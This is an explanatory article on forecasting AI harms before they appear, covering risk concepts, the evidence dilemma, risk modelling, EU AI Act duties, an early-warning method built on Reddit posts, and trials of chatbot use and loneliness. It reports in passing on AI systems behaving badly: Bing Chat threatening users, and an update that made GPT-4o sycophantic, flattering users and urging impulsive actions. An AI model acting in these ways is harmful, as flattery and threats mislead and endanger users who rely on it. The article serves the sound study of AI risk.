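# Forecasting AI risks that have not yet occurred

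## What it means to forecast an AI risk before it occurs

Forecasting AI risks means estimating the likelihood and severity of harms from artificial intelligence before they happen or become visible in statistics. Researchers at universities, AI companies and government institutes do this for harms as different as emotional dependence on chatbots, job losses and cyberattacks. Most of their work concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that can do many kinds of tasks. The practice is young, and its methods come largely from older fields such as nuclear engineering, aviation, insurance and public health. Researchers still disagree about how well those methods apply to AI.

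### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk analysts distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech mixes up. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as a wet floor in a supermarket. Harm is the resulting injury or loss, such as a broken wrist. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines hazard and risk in this way. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review for firms that aim to build AI as capable as people across most mental work, also quotes a leading industrial standard's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That definition suits a firm protecting its business plan, but probability and severity are more useful for harm to the public because they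 are two quantities a forecaster can look for.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in 100,000 of them suffers a certain serious harm each year. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001, or 10,000 a year. Yet a doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would wait fifty years on average to see one case. A near-certain small loss and a remote chance of catastrophe can give the same product, so analysts often report probability and severity separately.

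Harms can also escape notice because they are delayed or diffuse. A delayed effect appears months or years after the exposure that causes it, as when sunburn in childhood leads to skin cancer in middle age. By then, millions of others may have had the same exposure. A diffuse effect is too small to notice in one person or case but large when summed over a population. An extra gram of salt a day in a country's bread raises blood pressure too little for anyone to feel, but it causes more strokes across the population, and no single patient can trace their stroke to the bread. Bengio and colleagues point out in the Safety Report that companies have less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

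### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt measures that achieve nothing or do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments have made both mistakes. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. With tobacco, the mistake was delaying action on a real danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

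They argue that a high standard of evidence not only slows governments down but also leads them to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is a skewed sample of the harms. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published an account of what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily count a language model's openly hateful statements, and developers can train those away, but subtler prejudice in how the model describes people persists. A clean record is also weak evidence about failures without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

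Casper and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from this than their title suggests. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. They concede that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is also a reason to require model registration, incident reports and monitoring after release, because these processes produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such requirements.

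Casper and colleagues argue against people with differing views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that nobody can meaningfully put a probability on catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask that risks meet a high evidentiary standard before governments pursue "highly committal policy". A duty to file incident reports is not highly committal, so the two sides are closer on that question than they sound. They still disagree about how much weight an untested forecast deserves and whether light duties would lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues accept that reporting rules may lead to stricter ones, but say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

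The historical argument is the weaker part. Tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change are all cases in which the early warning was right. The list leaves out false alarms, so nobody can use it to work out how often early action is worthwhile. The ozone case does show that a forecast can be useful before it is proved, because scientists' prediction of the damage led people to look for it.

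### Model, use and harm

Forecasts of AI harm tend to combine three predictions without separating them: what a model will do, how people will use it, and what harm will follow. For example, a tester can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot that tends to flatter will approve of a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication. How many users will bring it such plans depends on their habits, so a researcher needs weeks or months of records to find out. It is harder still to predict whether more people will end up in hospital, because some of these patients would have stopped their medication anyway. The researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the chatbot.

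A forecaster can correctly predict how a model will behave but wrongly predict harm, because the behaviour is rare in practice, or is common but harmless because users ignore the model's advice. Models that pass their tests also sometimes cause harm, because they are used by people the testers did not anticipate.

### What goes into a forecast

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists what forecasting involves: studying usage data, analysing trends, modelling risks, predicting progress in capabilities, building models of AI's future impacts, and updating the forecasts as field tests and new usage data come in.

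After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept this list and added the classification of risks at the front. As an example of early detection, they cited a study of Reddit posts that found rising talk of emotional dependence on ChatGPT nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. They also called for trials of mental-health effects that start cautiously and expand gradually. Their largest change was to make societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures and misuse, a separate research area, because they said the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was insufficient.

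A smaller edit concerns the evidence dilemma. In the 2025 edition, the stated danger of waiting was that society might be unprepared or that mitigation might be impossible. In the 2026 edition, it was "systematic neglect of certain risks", with a citation to Casper and colleagues. Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, so the citation is not an independent endorsement, although the other participants had several rounds to object.

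Forecasters can learn quite different things from the inputs on these lists. A risk taxonomy, which is a sorted catalogue of possible harms, helps an analyst avoid overlooking one but contains no information about which are likely.

Usage data are records of what people do with an AI system, taken from company logs, donated chats or public posts. They can show that a behaviour exists and whether it is growing, sometimes very early. But they end when the user closes the window, so they usually don't show the consequences or what would have happened without the AI. They are also unrepresentative, because companies decide which logs to release and people who post about their chatbot are not typical users. The 2026 Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI at all. Those people leave no usage data, but they can still lose work to AI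 or fall for a scam made with it.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. For example, Bengio and colleagues calculate in the Safety Report that if the cost of developing a leading model keeps growing about 3.5-fold a year, as it has since 2020, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. But a curve that will keep rising and one that is about to flatten can fit the same early points equally well, so the data alone may not be enough to distinguish them. A sensible check is whether the fitted curve beats a baseline forecast, a simple prediction such as "no change".

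Forecasting capabilities means predicting which tasks future models will be able to do. Even a correct prediction leaves it unclear how the models will behave in use, because test performance is a poor guide to that. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models made errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

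To get from a capability to a harm, analysts build a risk model, a chain of steps with a probability or size attached to each. For the flattering chatbot, with invented numbers, it might run:

- 100 million people use the service.
- One in 1,000 of them raises a plan to stop medication, which makes 100,000 people.
- The model approves in 5% of those cases, which makes 5,000.
- In 1% of those, the approval causes a hospital stay that would not otherwise have happened, which makes 50.

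A risk model lets critics see which step to dispute. Here a developer can measure the third step before release, but the second and fourth are largely guesses. If each of the three proportions could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 2 to 1,350. The model shows this uncertainty but does not reduce it, and it omits any route to harm that its builder did not think of. Models of wider impacts, such as effects on employment, have the same weakness and require further assumptions about how firms and workers will respond.

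Where no data exist, forecasters ask experts. Song and colleagues recommend structured techniques such as the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires and members can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI companies, but warn that none of the techniques they review is sufficient for catastrophic risks. Agreement among panellists also doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate, since they may have read the same papers.

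Field tests, which study an AI system in the setting where people really use it, come closest to observing the harm itself. A user study measures how using the system affects the people taking part, and an uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without it. If researchers randomly assign people to use the system or not, they can estimate the counterfactual directly, which usage data almost never permit. Field tests take time, however, and may have limited external validity, meaning that their results may not hold for other people, settings and periods. For example, the effects on students who chat with a bot for a month in a study may not predict the effects on a lonely person who does so for three years.

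### The comparison with drug trials

Both editions of the Consensus compare field tests to clinical drug trials, in which researchers start with small, controlled studies and gradually move towards ordinary conditions. The comparison needs more explanation than the single sentence Song and colleagues give it, because the reasoning behind the phases is partly arithmetic.

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give it to patients to see whether it seems to work and what the common side effects are. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group. Trials start small so that few people have taken the drug if it turns out to be dangerous. Later groups are larger because rare side effects are unlikely to appear in small ones. If a side effect occurs in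 a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Rarest side effect with a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose is tolerable? | About 1 in 33, with 100 people |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? | About 1 in 100, with 300 people |
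| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | About 1 in 1,000, with 3,000 people |
| After approval | Thousands to millions | What did the trials miss? | About 1 in 10,000, with 30,000 people |

Seeing one case does not show that the drug caused it. For a diffuse effect, where many people would have the problem anyway, researchers need a comparison group and far more participants. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.02, which nobody would notice in themselves, requires 40,000.

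Monitoring a drug after approval catches harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in the trials, and harms to people the trials excluded, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when researchers in a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes after about 18 months of use.

Applied to AI, this reasoning supports expanding use in stages, with testing first on a few people under close watch and then on more people in more natural conditions. But the comparison fails for slow harms. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its trials, even though phase 3 alone commonly takes one to four years. Developers replace or alter their AI models within months, so a trial long enough to detect an 18-month effect would produce results for a version no longer in use. Researchers would then have to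 forecast how well those results apply to its successor.

Unlike a drug in a trial, a chatbot has no fixed dose. One person asks it for a recipe once a week and another confides in it for five hours every night, and the content of each conversation is different. Since users choose how much to use it, the most vulnerable may use it the most, and a simple comparison of heavy and light users will mix up the chatbot's effect with the reasons people turned to it. Finally, a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, but someone can lose a job to AI, or money to an AI-written fraud, without having used the system. A trial that enrols only users would miss both harms.

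### Who requires such forecasts

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part online. Companies that sign must model how each systemic risk could come about (Measure 3.3), estimate its probability and severity (3.4), and monitor the model after release (3.5), for instance through user feedback, public forums or privacy-preserving logs. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that risk modelling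 should shape the tests that companies run, and that findings from monitoring should be used to update the analysis.

Under these duties, a company may state its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which no later event could prove wrong. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence and job losses are not among them, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

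The Code is voluntary, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* still describes it that way in its account of the 17 July 2026 meeting. The duties behind it are binding and have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not a company signs the Code. As adopted, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine these providers from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

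## Early signs of emotional dependence in users' posts

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened on 1 December 2022, a day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its posts are usage data that anyone can read, unlike company logs. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025. They wanted to know whether someone following the forum could have spotted growing emotional dependence on ChatGPT before it became news. In the conference abstract, they claim that some significant effects "could, and perhaps should, have been identified sooner". They base this on a backtest, in which they ran a warning method over old posts as if the posts were arriving day by day.

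### From posts to counts

Dai and colleagues let the topics emerge from the text, because searching for a word such as "therapist" finds only what the researcher thought to look for. They first ran each post through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each post's list from at most four of 128 reusable components. This limit favors components that match something many posts share, such as login trouble or homework.

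The components have no names at first, so GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, proposed three for each, and the researchers kept the best one. They dropped 42 components that were too generic or too rare, or that concerned images or product releases, which left 86 topics. The model then marked each topic as present or absent in every post, by majority over three attempts. A topic's share is the fraction of a day's posts marked with it, averaged over 30 days.

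Running one model three times corrects its random errors but not its consistent ones. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had two different language models classify 1,506 popular posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, and the two agreed only moderately. Some of Dai and colleagues' topics are also broader than their names suggest. They illustrate "feelings of attachment or companionship" with a post by a user who merely finds that a newer model jokes less than the old one. The therapy topic seems reliable, since it also emerged when they sorted the posts with two other standard methods.

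### Tying a rise to a release

If nothing changed, a topic's share would stay roughly level. The researchers therefore described each topic's history as a line that can bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here λ(t) is the expected share on day *t*, β₀ is the starting level and τⱼ is the date of release *j*. The last term is zero until the release and then grows by one each day, so γⱼ is the change in slope, or bend, at that release. The fitting procedure keeps a bend only if it noticeably improves the fit. Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 resampled versions of the data and accepted a bend if it appeared in at least 50 of them.

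Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trend lines bend upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could also converse by voice. The bend appeared in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy and in 63 for attachment. Only 364 posts carry both labels, out of more than 5,000 labels in total.

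This is good evidence of a rise but weaker evidence that GPT-4o caused it. Between 10 January and 30 July 2024, the line can bend only on 13 May, so the procedure would probably assign a rise that began in April or June to that date as well. On 29 April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for details from earlier conversations, which might itself encourage attachment. GPT-4o was also cheaper than its predecessor and therefore more widely available, so different people may have started posting. Dai and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim in the formal sense.

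### An alarm that can run every day

Dai and colleagues propose PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) to detect a change in trend as it happens, which is much harder than seeing it afterwards in three years of data. PuLSE starts with a vocabulary of 64 topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks. Every day it checks how well the vocabulary describes new posts, and if the error has grown too large, it relearns the topics from all posts so far. In the backtest, it relearned them in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

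PuLSE also checks whether the topics an analyst has chosen to track are growing. The null hypothesis for each topic is that its expected share is at most 1.05 times its average share up to the day tracking began. An alert means the data have become hard to reconcile with that hypothesis.

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data, so checking every day raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each look, ten looks at accumulating data give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That chance keeps rising with further looks, so a daily monitor would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

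PuLSE avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with a pot of 1 and bets each day that the topic's share, *x*, will exceed the threshold, μ₀. She sets her stake, *s*, between 0 and 1 using only data from earlier days, and the day's result multiplies her pot by 1 + s(x − μ₀). If the threshold is 2% and she stakes the maximum, a day at 3% multiplies the pot by 1.01 and a day at 1% multiplies it by 0.99.

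If the null hypothesis is true, *x* is on average no higher than μ₀, so she cannot expect the pot to grow, whatever she stakes. Her chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 10%, however long she plays. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching 10, and her expected pot would be more than 10% of 10, and so more than the 1 she started with. So an analyst who waits for a pot of 10 can look every day without raising the false-alarm rate above 10%.

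Tracking several topics makes a false alarm more likely, so Dai and colleagues cap the total false-alarm rate at 10% and divide it among the topics. With three topics, each gets a third of that rate, and its pot has to reach 30 instead of 10. An analyst can replace one topic with another later, because the new topic takes over the old one's share and its test uses only posts that arrive after the change.

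The date Dai and colleagues highlight, 29 October 2024, assumes three tracked topics. More topics mean a later alert:

| Topics tracked | Pot needed for an alert | Alert for reliance on ChatGPT as therapist or confidant | Alert for gratitude towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 October 2024 | 25 October 2024 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 |
| 5 | 50 | 4 November 2024 | 20 November 2024 |
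| 10 | 100 | 13 November 2024 | 29 November 2024 |
| 64 | 640 | 16 December 2024 | 5 January 2025 |

The reliance test starts on the day of GPT-4o's release, and the gratitude test in September 2023 with an older vocabulary.

A margin of 5% is small. On a forum with about 107 posts a day, a topic that grows from 1% to 1.05% of posts gains about one extra post every 19 days. The test also treats the past average as exact, so a topic that was rare in the early posts by chance could eventually set off an alert even if people's underlying interest in it never changed.

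### Six months' warning, and of what

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, six months after the PuLSE alert.

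The October alert concerned a slow change in what people used ChatGPT for, and nobody could have predicted from it the fault in the update that OpenAI rolled back after a few days. But the alert might have given OpenAI a reason to test whether its updates were safe for people who relied on the model emotionally. OpenAI had no such test in April, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its checks before release. Some of its expert testers thought the new version "felt" slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

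The October 2024 alert was also less early than it seems. Dai and colleagues write that public debate about GPT-4o's behaviour began only in April 2025, but they also cite a *Washington Post* article on AI therapy from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. They describe the coverage at that time as mostly anecdotal, so a count would still have added information.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a report on the model's testing and risks, has a section on "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". During early tests, the company saw people use language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these cases appeared benign but that it wanted to investigate how the effects might develop over longer periods. It suggested that people might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact, which could help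 lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also warned that people could come to rely too much on a model that completes tasks and stores personal details.

This forecast identified a plausible route to harm and was right about the direction of use. But it gave no probability, date or size, and no decision depended on it. Emotional reliance could not have changed GPT-4o's overall risk rating, however common it became, because OpenAI derived that rating from four other categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

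In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was something "we didn't see as much even a year ago". Three months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been tracking such use for about a year. If so, a public alert in October 2024 would have added little to what OpenAI already suspected. It would have been more useful to regulators, doctors and journalists, who had no access to ChatGPT's logs.

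### How much the alert owes to hindsight

By 2026 Dai and colleagues knew that emotional reliance had turned out to matter, and they chose the topics closest to therapy by hand. An analyst in the spring of 2024 would have had a list of 64 topics without that knowledge. If she had tracked gratitude towards ChatGPT, she would have received an alert at about the same time. That alert would have been statistically correct, because posts expressing gratitude had become more common. The test can show that a topic is growing, but a person still has to judge whether the growth matters.

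The analyst could instead have tracked all 64 topics. The reliance alert would then have come on 16 December 2024, still four months before the rollback, and she would not have had to guess where to look. This is the best reply to the charge of hindsight. But over the three years, posts about ChatGPT's memory features grew 3.8-fold and posts about its hallucinations, or invented facts, grew eightfold, so those topics would probably have set off alerts too. Dai and colleagues report alert dates for only a handful of topics, so it is unclear how many other alerts she would have had to sort through.

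The timing also depends heavily on the vocabulary, which makes the warning fragile. A different vocabulary can move it by three months or eliminate it. The first vocabulary, from March 2023, included a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but that topic never raised an alert, even when it was the only one tracked. Dai and colleagues think it captured too little of how people later wrote about therapy. In the September 2023 vocabulary, the closest topic was medical and psychological advice. With three tracked topics, it would have raised an alert only in January or February 2025, depending on when the test began. The October date requires the April 2024 vocabulary, which PuLSE relearned a few weeks before GPT-4o came out. The researchers' rule determined that timing, so they did not pick it themselves.

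Because this success was identified in hindsight, a fairer test is to use the method before the outcome is known. Dai and colleagues now do this by updating their results daily on a public website.

### Who posts, and about what

The forum's 89,346 posters are a tiny fraction of the 700 million people who were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) finds that over half of ChatGPT's users have typically feminine names.

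A constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a level. If young men are always overrepresented on the forum, a fivefold rise is still a fivefold rise among the people who post there. The median poster wrote only one post in three years, and about half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time, so a few enthusiasts did not produce the rise.

A change in people's reasons for posting would be a more serious problem. Posts about education fell from 5.1% of the forum's posts to 1.2%. Yet *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study of OpenAI's own logs, found that about 10% of messages are requests for tutoring or teaching. Students evidently kept using ChatGPT for schoolwork but stopped thinking it was worth posting about. Similarly, posts about therapy could increase partly because the subject became controversial. People may also take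 a topic to another forum. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened in December 2024 and had more than 27,000 members by autumn 2025, so the decline in attachment posts on r/ChatGPT after April 2025 may only mean that some users had moved.

The logs show a broad shift towards personal use. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages kept falling through December 2025. However, most personal messages, such as requests for recipes, are not emotional.

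### Two per cent of messages, 30% of complaints

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Some users reacted as if they had lost a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of users' protests against the withdrawal, quotes one user as saying of their AI companion, Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT between 7 and 14 August. Of these, 1,332 were complaints about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations, and 406 of the complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. Chatterji and colleagues, however, found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. They used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, which a language model classified without any human reading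 them.

Both figures can be right because one is a share of complaints and the other a share of messages. In an invented example, 1,000 users send 100 messages each, and 50 of them each confide in the chatbot in 40 of their messages. Emotional messages are then 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%. If the company withdraws the model and 30 of those 50 users complain, along with 70 of the other 950, the confiding users account for 30% of complaints. A use can therefore be rare in the logs and still matter a great deal to the people involved.

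The count of 406 complaints may be too high, because only 164 of them, or 12% of all 1,332, carried the therapy or attachment label. Dai and colleagues found the rest by sorting two of the complaint topics more finely. The rest included posts that criticised emotional limits on the models or mourned a lost conversation. The 1.9% is probably too low. The sample left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted chats, which may well have been more intimate than average. The classifier also put each message into a single category, so a question about coping with anxiety could count as health or self-care.

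Public posts are a poor basis for estimating how common a use is. Chatterji and colleagues make this point about an earlier ranking, based on examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. But a low percentage can still represent a large number of messages. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 50 million.

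### From attachment to reported harm

A rise in posts about therapy does not show that users are worse off. Of the posts that Dai and colleagues labelled as therapy but not attachment, 20% also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues likewise found that many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI reported benefits and few reported harm, although some acknowledged emotional dependence. Many members had not been looking for a companion but became attached while using a chatbot for practical tasks. Members who were badly hurt may have left the forum, and their accounts are unlikely to be among the popular posts in a supportive community.

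*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who came forward to report harm. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected the accounts online between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 55% of the accounts described delusions, and four accounts mentioned a death by suicide. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot.

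In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, about a year after the forum posts started to rise. This timing fits a delayed effect, and the sycophantic update falls in the same period. But the survey opened in August 2025, when recent cases were freshest in people's minds, and the number of ChatGPT users was also growing fast. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as a preliminary signal and draw no conclusion about how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The accounts include no comparison group, so they cannot show whether some of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

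## Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

Accounts of harm like these lack a comparison group, which researchers can create by assigning people at random. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an early randomized trial of ChatGPT use. They paired it with a study of ChatGPT's logs, because people paid to take part in a trial may not behave like people who use the app by choice.

### The heaviest users

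Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage attachment. They classed anyone who ranked among a day's 1,000 most active voice users as a "power user" and tracked their conversations from then on.

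The study followed about 6,000 of these power users, all of whom used mostly English with ChatGPT, for three months. Most of the cues appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical user's conversations, or in none. The cues were common among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost completely. Most people's share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell during the study, while a small group's rose. The logs cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the rise, because a bereavement or a divorce could produce the same pattern.

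The team also ran a short survey on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users and the rest from randomly chosen voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey was voluntary and did not appear in the phone app, where voice mode first became available, so it may have missed some of the people the team most wanted to hear from. The team could match answers to conversation logs for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, which suggests that the automated search detected real differences between users.

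### Nine ways to use ChatGPT for a month

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people for the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, at least a month before the sycophantic update.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms of about 109 people. Each arm paired one of three versions of ChatGPT with one of three tasks. One version used only text, one used a neutral, professional voice, and one used a warmer, more "engaging" voice. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

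Participants filled in four questionnaires, which measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). The table gives the main results in points on each scale. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Socialising (0 to 5) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
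|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open topics | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between arms are small. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The last row gives a slope rather than a difference between two groups, so the size of its numbers can't be compared with those above it.

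The most worrying result in that row is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes one alternative explanation, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. In its summary of the work, the MIT Media Lab lists duration of use among the personal factors for which the design cannot establish causation.

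Fang and colleagues also adjusted the comparisons between versions for daily time, which the version itself affected. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer does harm, the adjustment removes part of the voice's harm from the result. A company deciding whether to release a voice mode needs to know the whole effect, including that of the extra minutes.

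The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but every arm used the chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours. About three in five recruits did not complete the trial, so anyone who found it upsetting could have left without affecting the results.

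### Taking the assistants away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse experiment, asking people to stop using AI assistants. It randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal use on a phone. The one-day group served as the control, because people who have also agreed to give something up are less likely to drop out or to answer differently because they know they are in an experiment.

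Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). A drop of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Both estimates have wide uncertainty and only 442 people answered the later survey, so the effect may not have grown.

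Participants in the fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their working hours did not change noticeably, and their mood and general well-being did not clearly improve.

Most participants used AI for productivity rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they could not ask a chatbot, some participants asked a relative for a recipe or talked through an idea with a colleague. If AI increases loneliness by replacing such conversations, PuLSE and other monitors of emotional posts would not detect it, because people don't post about conversations they didn't have. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, though. Only 7.7% of written answers explicitly described turning to others instead of AI, and 42% described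 little or no change in the participant's social life.

The main result warrants caution because participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for abstaining for one day. People who give up a useful tool for two weeks may want to believe that doing so helped them. But a general wish to report benefits should have raised their mood scores too, and it did not.

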